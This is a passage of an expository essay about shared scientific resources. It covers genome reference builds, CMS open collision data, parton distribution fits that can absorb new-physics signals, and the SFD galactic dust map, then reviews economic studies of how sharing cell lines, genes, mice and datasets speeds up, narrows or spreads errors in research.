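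A difference between builds also doesn't mean the newer one is right. Moez Dawood, who worked on the exome comparison, told Curtin that the older build was sometimes better. After moving to GRCh38, laboratories missed variants in *U2AF1* because of changes to the reference sequence. Schneider and colleagues thought that GRCh38 had gained a genuine second copy of *KCNE1*, a gene on chromosome 21, and warned that earlier results for the gene might be wrong. Later work showed the second copy was false, and Aggarwal and colleagues now tell laboratories to mask it.

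One common complaint about GRCh37 also applies to its replacement, GRCh38. Pennekamp and colleagues say that GRCh37 has the less common letter at roughly 1.9 million positions, which leads to wrong results for people with the common one. The GRC corrected only 8,248 individual positions for GRCh38, so outside the longer stretches it replaced, most of those letters must still be there.

### Corrections that leave the coordinates alone

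The GRC can correct an error without moving any positions by publishing a *patch*, a separate piece of sequence with a record of where it belongs on the chromosome. The chromosome sequence itself doesn't change. Fix patches correct errors, and novel patches add other versions of regions that vary between people. Folland and colleagues count 164 fix patches and 90 novel patches for GRCh38, about 90 million letters in total.

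Patches are a sensible compromise, but many laboratories don't use them. Most alignment software treats patches as extra copies, like GRCh38's alternative sequences, so a laboratory that simply adds them may miss variants. Leaving them out keeps the original errors. Patches also contain only some of the GRC's corrections. By June 2013, GRCh37 had 204 patches, covering 3.15% of its chromosomes, and users still needed a new build to get the remaining corrections.

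As a result, several different sets of files go by the name GRCh38. Folland and colleagues compare seven:

| File set | Alternative sequences | Patches | Decoys | Virus | HLA versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary assembly | No | No | No | No | No |
| GRCh38.p14 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| full | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| no_alt | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| no_alt_plus_hs38d1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
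| full_plus_hs38d1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GATK Resource Bundle | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Decoys are extra human sequences that catch reads that might otherwise align in the wrong place. The virus is Epstein-Barr, which is common in human samples, and HLA genes are part of the immune system. Only one of the seven sets includes the patches.

A position on a chromosome means the same thing in every set, so reports remain compatible. But the reads may align differently, so two laboratories that both name GRCh38 in their methods can get different variants from the same data. As with "an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50", researchers need to specify which file they used. GRCh37 has a smaller version of this problem because the copy that the University of California, Santa Cruz distributes as hg19 has an outdated sequence for mitochondrial DNA, the small separate genome in a cell's energy-producing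 parts.

The Genome Reference Consortium (GRC) says on its website that it has decided to "indefinitely postpone" the next build, GRCh39, while it evaluates new models, including those from the T2T and pangenome projects. The statement is undated, but a user had quoted it by about 2020 in the Biostars forum thread *Timeline for hg39 human genome?*. The GRC also promises patches at regular intervals, but in May 2026 Folland and colleagues still gave 2022 as the year of the latest one, so both new builds and patches seem to have slowed down a lot.

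### The case for staying put

One respectable argument for changing a reference genome rarely is that a person can gain or lose variants under a new build without any change in their DNA. *Is it time to change the reference genome?* (Ballouz, Dobin and Gillis, 2019) compares the reference to the metal block in France that defined the kilogram until 2019. If the block lost a few atoms, the measured mass of everything else changed.

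Ballouz and colleagues also argue that an imperfect reference is often good enough. Researchers have learned to work around its faults, for example by masking repetitive regions or adding known variants before alignment. Schneider and colleagues value stability too, and present patches as a way to keep improving the reference while large projects continue on fixed coordinates.

Both papers favor a change. Schneider and colleagues recommend GRCh38 for all types of analysis. Ballouz and colleagues want a consensus genome, with the most common letter at each position. In their trial, this reduced the number of single-letter variants that a typical person carries on both copies from about 1.5 million to 0.5 million. Replacing single letters wouldn't shift any positions, so most existing software could handle the change. But it would repeat the factor V Leiden problem at about two million places,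 because an old record that lists no variant there would no longer mean the same thing.

Stability matters most in a long study. If researchers analyse one group of patients on GRCh37 and a later group on GRCh38, some of the differences between the groups will come from the change of reference genome. To avoid this, they can finish the study on GRCh37, keep the raw reads and realign everything to GRCh38 afterwards. The argument for staying on GRCh37 is much weaker for a patient without a diagnosis, who needs a correct result more than one that can be compared with earlier results.

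The need to compare results is now also a reason to leave GRCh37. The current gnomAD release and the MANE transcripts both use GRCh38, so a laboratory on the old build has to convert its results before it can compare them with most new data. The same need now favours GRCh38 over its possible successors. Pennekamp and colleagues say that T2T-CHM13 has limited clinical use at present because MANE, gnomAD and ClinVar still use GRCh38.

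## What did shared data and shared fits in physics teach their users?

Physicists share both raw recordings and finished fits, and the two cause different problems. The first outsiders to analyse collision data from the Large Hadron Collider lacked information that the people who recorded it took for granted. A fit, such as a table of what a proton contains or a map of the dust in our galaxy, may already have absorbed the effect that someone later uses it to look for. Astronomers have found signs of this in a widely used dust map, and particle physicists have demonstrated it in simulations.

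### Public collision data

The CMS collaboration runs one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. In November 2014, the collaboration began releasing research-grade data, starting with collisions from 2010. Tripathee, Xue and colleagues (2017) believed that no particle physics experiment had done this before. Their paper, *Jet Substructure Studies with CMS Open Data*, was the first outside analysis of the 2010 data.

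The team studied *jets*, the narrow sprays of particles produced when a collision knocks a quark or gluon out of a proton. They wanted to see how a jet divides into two smaller sprays, a pattern that helps physicists recognise heavy particles. The 2010 data suited this study because the collider was still running at low intensity, so few collisions overlapped in the same recording.

An LHC detector can't store every collision, so it uses *triggers*, automatic rules that choose which ones to record. One CMS trigger fires when a jet's momentum at right angles to the beam seems to exceed 30 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for momentum). Ordinary jets are so common that CMS recorded only a fraction of the events that set off this trigger. Between 85 and 115 GeV, each event in the team's sample represented about 850 that had set it off. Anyone who counted these events without weighting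 them would badly misjudge how common weak and strong jets are.

Triggers also miss some jets just above their thresholds. Tripathee and colleagues compared neighbouring triggers to find where each one caught nearly all jets, and used the 30 GeV trigger only from 85 GeV upwards. The table follows their selection of events.

| Selection step | Events left | Share of the download |
|---|---|---|
| The whole jet dataset | 20,022,826 | 100% |
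| Only runs that CMS had validated | 16,341,187 | 81.6% |
| The right trigger fired for the strongest jet | 894,366 | 4.5% |
| The jet passes quality checks | 843,128 | 4.2% |
| The jet is in the central part of the detector | 768,687 | 3.8% |

The trigger step removed about 15.4 million events, far more than all the other steps together. CERN's data portal had instructions to keep only the validated runs but, to the team's knowledge, no mention of the trigger problem. Tripathee and colleagues don't explain the omission. CMS members have to choose a trigger for any analysis, so perhaps nobody thought to explain it on the dataset's page. The rejected events weren't necessarily faulty. Many had only weaker jets, and some would be useful in a study based on other triggers.

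The team found another problem when it added up how much collision data the files contained. The total was 309.5 inverse picobarns, the usual unit, but the official figure was 31.79. The discrepancy turned out to be a known limitation of the files. It didn't affect the jet study, which compared only the shapes of distributions, but a user who calculated a collision rate from the files would have been wrong by a factor of almost ten.

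### Why good agreement wasn't enough

Tripathee and colleagues compared the jets with the output of three simulation programs, Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa, and mostly found good agreement. They couldn't tell whether the agreement was robust or accidental, because the programs simulate the particles that leave a collision, while the data contain only what the detector recorded. For example, a neutral pion decays into two photons, which CMS sometimes records as one. A fair comparison would either pass the simulated particles through a model of the detector or remove the detector's effects from the data.

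The team could do neither. The 2010 release had no simulated samples, and running the full CMS detector simulation would have taken more computing power than they had. They tried Delphes, a faster public simulator, but its standard settings blurred the jets too much.

Detector effects can make the wrong simulation program look right. The number of particles in a jet matched Herwig and Sherpa rather well when all particles were counted, but moved closer to Pythia when the count included only charged particles, which CMS measures more precisely. For most other quantities, the charged-particle version agreed better with the simulations than the full version did. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the remaining detector effects are.

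### Worked examples

Some obstacles were merely tedious. The CMS software took about 10 minutes to load its settings at the start of each run, which slowed debugging. The instructions were scattered across wiki pages, lectures, theses and code repositories, and some pages required a CERN login. The team overcame these problems with help from people in CMS and its sister experiment ATLAS, and suggested that the collaborations appoint an official contact for outside users.

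The lack of worked examples was more serious. Tripathee and colleagues had hoped to check their methods by reproducing the jet momentum spectrum that CMS had published from its 2010 data. They gave up for two reasons. The triggers for the weakest jets were in a separate, overlapping dataset, and the team wasn't confident it could combine the two correctly. The published spectrum also counted every jet, whereas their analysis used only the strongest jet in each event. CMS supplied example files, but to the team's knowledge none included the trigger selection, quality checks and energy corrections of a real analysis.

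They recommended that CMS publish complete example analyses, with code, that reproduce official results where possible, and considered this even more important than better documentation. A newcomer working from a description can leave out a correction without noticing, but one who runs an example with a known answer will see that the result is wrong. Like any rerun, this checks the user's work but not the data.

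The team's other recommendations also concern what an outsider needs in practice:

- Keep releasing research-grade data, after a delay that gives the collaboration the first chance to use it.
- Supply one agreed list of particles for each collision, so that users don't have to choose between several versions.
- Add simulated samples that show how the detector responds.
- Offer a smaller selection of usable events, and keep the full files for experts.
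- Provide simpler software that runs without the whole CMS system.

A smaller selection binds everyone who uses it to some of its makers' choices. Tripathee and colleagues reduced two terabytes of files to 725 megabytes, keeping only the particles in the strongest jet of each selected event, and planned to publish the result. That file would save another jet researcher months of work, but it would be useless to someone studying the second-strongest jet.

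CMS had already met one of the requests when the paper came out. Its 2011 data, released in April 2016, came with simulated samples, which let outsiders estimate at least some of the detector's effects. CMS has since added software containers, which let the old programs run on modern computers, as well as workshops and a public forum for users' questions. These changes are welcome because the first team got much of the information it needed from personal contacts.

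### Fits of the proton

Collision data are a record that users analyse as they choose. A *parton distribution function* (PDF) is closer to trained weights, because a team fits it to data and other people use the fitted function in their own calculations.

A proton consists of quarks, antiquarks and gluons, together called partons. When two protons collide at high energy, the important encounter is usually between one parton from each. A physicist who wants to predict the result has to know how much of its proton's momentum each parton is likely to carry. A PDF, written f(x, Q), describes how common a type of parton is with the fraction x of the momentum when the collision probes the proton at energy Q. The predicted rate of a process is

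rate = Σ ∫∫ f_i(x₁, Q) f_j(x₂, Q) σ̂_ij dx₁ dx₂

where σ̂_ij is the calculated rate for partons of types i and j, and the sum covers all the pairs that can produce the process.

The usual theoretical methods predict how f changes with Q, but not how it depends on x, so physicists have to fit the dependence on x to experimental data. The same PDFs apply to different processes, so a fit to one kind of collision can help predict another. Without a shared fit, every group searching for new particles would first have to combine thousands of measurements from dozens of experiments.

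PDFs also come with an error set. NNPDF, a collaboration that fits PDFs with neural networks, makes one like this:

1. Take the measurements and add random noise of the same size as their experimental errors, including any correlations between the errors.
2. Fit the PDFs to this noisy copy.
3. Repeat with new noise, for example 100 times, and publish every fit. Each one is called a *replica*.

A user then makes the same prediction with every replica, taking the average as the best estimate and the spread as its uncertainty. For example, if the replicas predict 50 events with a standard deviation of 4, a count of 53 is consistent with the prediction. Other teams publish a single best fit and pairs of shifted versions, each pair showing how far the data allow the fit to move in one direction.

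This is a big improvement on a single file of ImageNet weights, from which users can't learn how another training run would have turned out. But the spread among the replicas reflects only some kinds of error. All the replicas assume the same theory, so if it is wrong, they can all be wrong in the same direction and still agree closely, as can an ensemble of reward models trained on the same flawed preferences.

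### How a fit can absorb a discovery

The theory in question is the Standard Model, the accepted account of the known particles and forces. Suppose that an undiscovered heavy particle raises the rate of some process by a fraction δ at the highest energies. Write L for the combined effect of the two protons' PDFs. The measured rate is then

measured = (1 + δ) × σ̂ × L.

A team that fits the PDFs with the Standard Model sets δ to zero, so it needs a larger L to match the data:

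L_fit = (1 + δ) × L.

Another group now uses this fit to search for the particle. The group's Standard Model prediction, σ̂ × L_fit, exactly equals the measured rate, so the search finds nothing. If δ is 0.2, the published PDFs contain 20% too many of the relevant parton pairs.

In practice, the fit also has to match measurements that the new particle doesn't affect. The effects of heavy particles grow rapidly with energy, while PDFs change only slowly, so lower-energy data usually limit how much a fit can change to absorb those effects. This protection is weakest for partons with a large share of the momentum, because the high-energy collisions that provide the most information about them are also the ones in which new heavy particles would be easiest to see.

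Carrazza, Degrande and colleagues (2019), in *Can New Physics hide inside the proton?*, tried this on 3,092 existing measurements of electrons and other light particles fired at protons and nuclei. They added four hypothetical interactions, one each for up, down, strange and charm quarks. First they kept the published PDFs fixed and worked out which strengths of each interaction the data allowed. This counts some data twice, because those measurements had already been used to fit the PDFs. They then fitted the PDFs and the interactions together. The table gives the 90% ranges with one interaction switched on at a time.

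| Interaction with | PDFs fixed | PDFs fitted at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Up quarks | -0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.5 |
| Down quarks | -1.6 to 0.4 | -1.1 to 0.8 |
| Strange quarks | -2.8 to 4.2 | -4.5 to 3.6 |
| Charm quarks | -2.6 to 1.2 | -2.4 to 0.7 |

Carrazza and colleagues describe the new ranges as somewhat broader, but only the range for strange quarks is, and the others mostly shifted. So the double counting did little harm in this case, though a shift could still matter to someone testing a particular value.

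The PDFs absorbed part of the added interactions, since refitting them always improved the match with the data. The gluon PDF could change by about as much as its stated uncertainty. But Carrazza and colleagues concluded that such effects "cannot be completely 'fitted away'". For one choice of interactions, the match got rapidly worse as the team included data from higher energies, while the match for the Standard Model stayed about the same.

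Their data reached only about 250 GeV. Hammou, Kassabov and colleagues (2023), in *Hide and seek*, looked ahead to the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that will record far more collisions, and used simulated results up to 4,000 GeV. They borrowed a method called a *closure test*, in which researchers invent the truth and check whether a fit recovers it:

1. Take a published set of PDFs and pretend that it describes the proton perfectly.
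2. Add a heavy particle to the laws of physics.
3. Simulate 4,771 measurements in this invented world, with realistic errors.
4. Fit new PDFs to them, assuming that the heavy particle doesn't exist.
5. Check whether the usual quality tests show that something is wrong.

The quality tests use χ², which adds up the squared differences between the data and the fit, measured in units of the experimental error. For n data points, χ² should be about n. NNPDF flags a dataset if χ²/n is above 1.5 and

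(χ² − n) / √(2n) > 2.

Each of the simulated high-energy datasets has 16 points and would be examined further only if its χ² exceeded 27.3. A much lower limit would raise too many false alarms, because real data fluctuate. But if the fit adjusts smoothly to match a new effect, χ² may stay well below the limit.

Hammou and colleagues studied two hypothetical particles, the Z′ and the W′. When a quark and an antiquark annihilate, they can produce two charged leptons (electrons or muons) or one charged lepton and a neutrino. The Z′ mainly affects the first process, and the W′ affects both. A W′ with a mass of 13.8 TeV, nearly the full collision energy of the upgraded LHC, would still change some rates by more than 20%.

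The PDFs absorbed the W′ without visibly worsening the fit. Contamination occurred only in this case, not with the Z′. A likely reason is that both processes depend on many of the same quarks and antiquarks. The Z′ leaves the neutrino process almost unchanged, so PDFs adjusted to absorb it in one process would give wrong predictions for the other.

A contaminated fit could cause a later search for the W′ to exclude the true answer. It could also give wrong predictions for processes that the W′ doesn't affect, and physicists might mistake the mismatch for a discovery. But measuring those processes could also expose the bad PDFs. Hammou and colleagues suggest doing this with low-energy experiments outside the LHC that count antiquarks with a large share of the momentum.

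Experimenters don't have to wait for those measurements. *Tailored PDFs for New Physics searches* (2026) compares two remedies on simulated data. One, a conservative fit, leaves out the high-energy measurements that the new particle might affect. The other fits the PDFs and the new effect together, as Carrazza and colleagues did. Both recovered the hidden effect and clearly ruled out the Standard Model alone. With the contaminated PDFs, overall agreement with the data worsened by less than half a standard deviation, too little to raise much suspicion.

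Both remedies give wider uncertainties than a search with the true PDFs would. The conservative fit excludes some of the best data on partons with a large share of the momentum. The joint fit keeps those data but requires specifying the new effect in advance, and the PDFs could still absorb an effect that nobody thought of. *Precision phenomenology of the PDF-BSM interplay* (2025), a thesis that includes the team's work, explains that the test is part of the public SIMUnet code, so other physicists can try it on their own models.

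Hammou and colleagues show that a PDF set can be fine for predicting ordinary processes but unsuitable for a particular search. Before choosing a set, a group therefore needs to know which measurements went into the fit, as well as how large its stated uncertainty is. Because the study used simulated data, it doesn't show that today's PDFs are masking the effects of a new particle.

### A map of the Milky Way's dust

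Dust in our galaxy dims the light from other galaxies and makes it redder. Since 1998 astronomers have usually corrected for this with SFD, a dust map by David Schlegel, Douglas Finkbeiner and Marc Davis. The 2017 review *Interstellar Extinction* counts more than 9,000 studies that used it.

The map gives a reddening, E(B−V), for every direction in the sky. This is how much more the dust dims blue light than yellow-green light, in magnitudes, the astronomers' scale of brightness. Multiplying it by about 3.1 gives the dimming in yellow-green light. A reddening of 0.10 means a dimming of 0.31 magnitudes, which makes a galaxy look about 25% fainter.

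Schlegel and his colleagues inferred the reddening from satellite measurements of infrared light at a wavelength of 100 micrometres, where warm dust glows. They removed bright points and the glow of dust in the solar system, and corrected for the temperature of the remaining dust. *Modeling the anomaly of surface number densities of galaxies* (2014) points out that the next step assumes the corrected glow is proportional to the amount of dust. Finally, Schlegel's team calibrated the conversion from glow to reddening with a few hundred elliptical galaxies whose true colours they could estimate.

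In *Measuring Reddening with SDSS Stellar Spectra and Recalibrating SFD*, Schlafly and Finkbeiner (2010) checked that scale with 261,496 stars. A star's spectrum reveals its temperature, chemical composition and surface gravity, which almost completely determine its colour. If the star looks redder than expected, dust is the likely reason. They confirmed their earlier result that astronomers should multiply the SFD reddening by 0.86.

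People usually call this a 14% correction because the true reddening is 14% lower than the map's. The map's values are therefore about 16% too high, since 1/0.86 is about 1.16. For the galaxy above, the reddening drops from 0.10 to 0.086 and the loss of light from 25% to about 22%.

The earlier result and the new one both used colours from the same survey, so they weren't fully independent. A better check comes from *An all-sky 3D dust map Based on Gaia and LAMOST* (2025), which used stars from two other projects and found a factor of 0.834 away from the plane of the Milky Way, close enough to support the recalibration. But a single factor can't correct the whole map. *Modeling the anomaly* cites reports that SFD gives too much reddening where the dust is thick, and *Validations and Corrections of the SFD and Planck Reddening Maps* (2022) cites work that found it gives too little where the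 dust is cold.

Schlafly and Finkbeiner left the map file unchanged and published a table for converting its values into dimming for 88 colour filters. Like a patch for the reference genome, the table corrects the results without replacing the resource that everyone already uses, but users have to know about it. *Available Dust Maps*, a documentation page for the Python package dustmaps, says to apply the table to the package's SFD values. The table already includes the factor of 0.86, so a user who multiplies the map by 0.86 first will correct it twice and reduce the values by 26% instead of 14%. If a paper says only that it "corrected for dust with SFD", readers can't tell whether the map's values were corrected once, twice or not at all.

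### Distant galaxies in the dust map

A scale error is fairly easy to correct once someone has measured it. The SFD dust map also has errors that correlate with the positions of the galaxies astronomers want to study.

*The effect of FIR emission from SDSS galaxies* reports that in the clearest parts of the sky, the number of galaxies rose with the amount of dust in the SFD map, although a telescope should detect fewer galaxies where there is more dust. The paper attributes this to warm dust in the galaxies themselves. The satellites also recorded that dust's infrared glow, and the map counts part of it as dust in the Milky Way. *Detection of Far Infrared Emission from Galaxies and Quasars* (2012) later detected this glow by averaging the map around many known galaxies. It amounted to about a thousandth of a magnitude, too little to matter for most purposes.

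Chiang and Ménard (2018), in *Extragalactic Imprints in Galactic Dust Maps*, turned the idea into a general test. Dust in the Milky Way should not line up with galaxies billions of light-years behind it. If a map tends to show more dust near distant galaxies than elsewhere, the excess must come from the galaxies. They compared 10 maps with galaxies and quasars at known distances and found an excess in nine. These included every map based on infrared light, even one whose makers had tried to filter out the glow of distant galaxies.

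The nine also included maps based on the colours of stars. Part of the problem is probably that star catalogues contain some galaxies and quasars that software has misclassified as stars. The one clean map used radio waves from hydrogen gas, but it is an imperfect substitute because it relies on the assumption that gas and dust occur in the same ratio everywhere.

An error of a thousandth of a magnitude changes a galaxy's brightness by only about 0.1%. If the errors were random, they would average out over millions of galaxies. These don't, because the map overcorrects most where galaxies are most crowded. The correction makes the galaxies there look slightly too bright, so a few more of them pass a survey's brightness limit, and the crowded region looks more crowded than it is. If δ is the true excess of galaxies in a region, Chiang and Ménard show that the measured excess is roughly

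δ_measured = δ + α × δμ

where δμ is the false gain in brightness and α, usually about 1, describes how quickly the number of galaxies grows towards fainter ones. An extra 0.001 hardly matters in a rich cluster. It can matter when δ itself is tiny, as it is for galaxies spread over a wide range of distances.

Yi-Kuan Chiang then removed most of the imprint. *Corrected SFD* (2023) describes how he built 180 template maps from the positions of more than 600 million galaxies, combined them to reproduce the false signal in SFD, and subtracted the result. *CSFD* (2023), the project page at ASIAA, a Taiwanese astronomy institute, provides the corrected map, the original, the subtracted signal, an estimate of its error and a guide to the most reliable parts of the sky. Releasing both maps is good practice because users can run an analysis with each and see whether the difference matters. The correction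 doesn't rescale the map, so users presumably still need Schlafly and Finkbeiner's conversion.

The difference did matter in *A Detection of Circumgalactic Dust at Megaparsec Scales with Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), a search for thin dust far outside other galaxies. The study found significant dimming more than about 4.5 million light-years from a sample of luminous red galaxies when it used the corrected map, and less when it used the original SFD map. One explanation is that the glow of galaxies in those regions was counted as Milky Way dust in SFD, so correcting for that dust cancelled some of the dimming the search was meant to measure. That would be the same kind of error as a PDF that hides a W′. The evidence isn't clear-cut, though, because changing maps had quite a different effect on another galaxy catalogue in the same study.

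Replacing SFD is much easier than replacing a reference genome. The corrected map gives the same quantity for the same directions in the sky, so a user of dustmaps can switch with a small change to the code. *Stellar reddening map from DESI imaging and spectroscopy* (2024) avoids infrared maps altogether and goes back to the colours of stars, partly because of the contamination that Chiang and Ménard found. DESI also takes spectra of its stars, which should make it harder to mistake a galaxy for a star. Anyone can check the new map for contamination by repeating Chiang and Ménard's test, which requires only the map and a catalogue of distant galaxies.

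## Does a shared resource speed up a field, narrow it or spread its errors?

A shared resource can speed up a field, and there is fairly good evidence from biology that easier access also brings in new researchers and new questions. It can also narrow a field if everyone adopts the same mediocre option. Errors become harder to notice because studies that rely on the same resource tend to have the same errors.

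These effects are hard to measure because nobody can rerun the history of genetics without its reference genome or astronomy without its dust map. Economists have come closest to measuring them in biology, where some materials and data became easier to obtain for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### Cell lines in a public library

Comparing citations for shared and unshared materials would be misleading, because scientists tend to put their most useful materials into public collections. Articles about those materials would get more citations even if sharing had no effect. To avoid this problem, *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) studied three collections of cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories can keep growing for years. All three had moved into the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the largest public library of such materials,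 for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Two moved because the institutes that kept them were short of money, and one because the scientist in charge changed jobs.

Furman and Stern paired 108 articles that each first described a cell line with 108 others from the same journals, usually on closely related subjects, and tracked citations to both before and after the move. Suppose an article about a cell line gets 10 citations a year before the move and 8 afterwards, while its partner goes from 4 to 2. Articles lose citations as they age, and the partner's drop by half suggests that the first article would have fallen to 5 without the move. By this estimate, the move raised its citations by 60%, from 5 to 8, even though the actual number fell.

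Those numbers are invented, but the real estimates were similar or higher. The move raised citations by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. The articles about cell lines had over 220% more citations than their partners overall, so a comparison without the "before" period would have greatly overstated the library's effect. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a gain of 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones. This may be because ATCC tests the identity and health of the cells it receives, which matters more when readers have less confidence in the journal.

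Other scientists could already get these cell lines by asking the people who kept them. The study therefore compares a professional library with informal sharing, and provides little evidence about what happens when a laboratory keeps its materials to itself. Also, about two-thirds of the articles came from a single collection.

More citations don't necessarily mean more research. If a biologist switches from one cell line to a similar one at ATCC, the article about the second line gains a citation, but the amount of research stays the same. To reduce this problem, Furman and Stern chose specialised cell lines with few close substitutes. They also checked whether articles about likely substitutes lost citations.

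This study would be difficult to repeat with AI weights because laboratories often publish weights with the paper describing them, which leaves no earlier period for comparison.

### Genes under contract

The race to sequence the human genome gave economists another comparison. The public Human Genome Project let anybody use its data, while the private company Celera restricted the use of its own. *Heidi Williams: IP on Genes* (2011), a post on the law blog Written Description, explains that Celera used contracts, which were separate from gene patents, to limit redistribution and require licences for commercial use. Celera's restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, at most two years later.

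Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on Celera's genes by 20% to 30%. The effect outlasted the restrictions. Perhaps researchers who began with a freely available gene built up knowledge and tools that made later studies of that gene easier. That would be a mild form of lock-in, similar to the advantage GRCh37 kept because of its databases.

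Williams found similar reductions with a range of statistical methods, which makes it less likely that the whole gap arose because Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with. That could have happened if, for example, public laboratories had sequenced the most promising genes first.

Displacement is harder to rule out. If a team avoided a Celera gene and studied a public one instead, the gap between the two groups of genes would grow even though the total amount of research stayed the same. The 20% to 30% estimate is good evidence that access affects which genes people study, but it probably overstates how much research was lost.

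### Mice and new research directions

A field could grow faster even if everyone in it asked the same questions. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) tested this using research on genetically engineered mice, which biologists use to study how particular genes work. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that limited the intellectual property restrictions on academics who used certain types of these mice. The researchers linked individual mice to the papers about them, then compared follow-on research for affected and unaffected mice before and after the agreements.

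Research on the affected mice increased, which Murray and colleagues attribute to a wider range of research paths. New researchers also entered the area. The study found no decline in the engineering of new mice, although weaker property rights could have discouraged it.

The main weakness is that the agreements covered particular kinds of mice. If those mice were becoming popular anyway, some of the growth would have happened without the agreements. Rising popularity seems less likely to explain the greater variety, though, because it usually draws people towards similar experiments.

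### A few datasets for most papers

Machine learning researchers share datasets freely, yet their work has become more concentrated. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as image generation and sentiment analysis. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public website that linked papers to the datasets they used.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if a task's papers use all its datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For n datasets, where dataset i has xᵢ uses and the average is x̄, the formula is

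G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Multiplying G by n/(n − 1) corrects for small samples. Suppose seven of a task's ten papers use one dataset and the other three each use a different one. The differences add up to 36 and the denominator is 80, so G is 0.45. There are four datasets, so the corrected value is 0.45 × 4/3 = 0.60.

In 2020, the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for the concentration of dataset use. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The estimated change was smaller for language tasks, and was a rise or a fall depending on the statistical model. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

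In most tasks, researchers created more datasets than they borrowed from elsewhere, but they used the borrowed ones more. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested their methods on a dataset made for image generation. In more than half of computer vision tasks, researchers borrowed at least 71.9% of the datasets they used from another task.

These figures don't establish what causes the pattern. Researchers may choose the same dataset because it is good, because reviewers expect it or because nobody else can afford to make one. The Gini coefficient can also rise when people publish small datasets that hardly anybody uses. If one dataset has 70% of the uses and six others have 5% each, the corrected value is 0.65, although the leading dataset is no more dominant than in the example above.

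Researchers in a field may rely heavily on one dataset because it makes their results comparable, not because they are short of ideas. The danger is that they will tune their methods to the test. For example, training networks on random crops raised their ImageNet scores but also biased them toward texture.

### When accurate data sends everybody the wrong way

People often search where the light is good, whether or not they are likely to find what they want there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a game for five players and five mountains. Each mountain hides a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). The players choose a mountain, see what everybody found, and choose again. Several players can pick the same mountain, and each earns the full value of the gem.

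In one version, a topaz is worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. An unexplored mountain is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

on average. Now suppose that everybody is told where a ruby is. A player who takes it twice earns 12. A player who explores first can expect 4 in the first round. In the second, there is a 20% chance of having found a diamond, and otherwise the ruby is still available, which gives an average of 7. Exploring is therefore worth 11 and the ruby 12, so a sensible player takes the ruby. If everybody does so, nobody ever finds a diamond.

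Without the hint, the five players do best by spreading out over the five mountains and then all moving to the best one. This earns them an average of about 13 each, so the accurate hint makes everybody worse off by about 1.

The hint could still be useful. If one player took the ruby and the other four explored, they could earn about 13.4 each on average. But the explorers would give up the ruby to make a discovery that benefits everyone, so each player has a reason to leave the exploring to somebody else.

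The table shows how 120 people did over 480 rounds, with slightly different values for the gems. The last column counts only rounds that contained a diamond.

| What players knew at the start | Earnings, share of the maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Location of a topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Location of a ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
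| Location of a diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

People explored more than the theory predicts for a purely self-interested group, which would have explored nothing once it knew about a ruby. Competition also weakened the tendency for knowledge of the ruby to reduce the chance of finding a diamond. The reduction was roughly half as large when only the first three players on a mountain could earn anything, and it disappeared when only the first player could.

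Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same effect in research on the genetic causes of disease, and they give two inherited conditions as examples. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between the gene *APOA1* and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. Researchers concentrated on that gene and didn't identify the real cause, *ABCA1*, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a bowel condition, produced only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

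To test the idea on thousands of diseases, they took the strongest genetic link known for each disease by 2000 and graded it as weak, middling or strong, using a database of published evidence. Diseases with a middling link were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak links, and a breakthrough took 1.7 years longer on average. (The paper's abstract gives a larger difference of 16 points.)

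Some diseases may have no strong gene to find. To get closer to cause and effect, the team used the fact that many human genes are cheaper to study because they have a counterpart in mice. If a disease happens to have many middling genes of this kind, researchers are more likely to come across one early. This method gives a much larger effect, 60 percentage points, but that figure is hard to take literally because the comparison group includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000.

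The grades are also a problem because they depend partly on how many sources support a link, so research after 2000 could raise a gene's grade from middling to strong. The middling group would then consist of leads that didn't work out, and progress on those diseases would look slow whatever the researchers had done. The experiment is convincing evidence that the streetlight effect can occur. The genetic data also suggest an effect, but its size in real research remains quite uncertain.

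### Why openness can both widen and narrow research

The results for mice and for genes can both be right, even though they look contradictory. An engineered mouse makes many experiments cheaper without revealing which one will succeed, so researchers with different interests can use it to study different questions. A moderate link between a gene and a disease makes one project look safer than all the others, so researchers may still choose that project even when their interests differ.

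The studies also made different comparisons. Murray and colleagues compared the same kind of resource under looser and tighter restrictions, while Hoelzemann and colleagues compared diseases, or groups of players, that had different information. Free access to a mouse could widen research on that mouse while a promising early result narrows the search for a disease gene.

Many shared resources give researchers both a tool and a hint about what to work on. A benchmark dataset saves them from collecting their own pictures, and its list of top scores shows which kind of result is likely to get published. This may be why machine learning researchers have plenty of shared datasets but still concentrate on a few.

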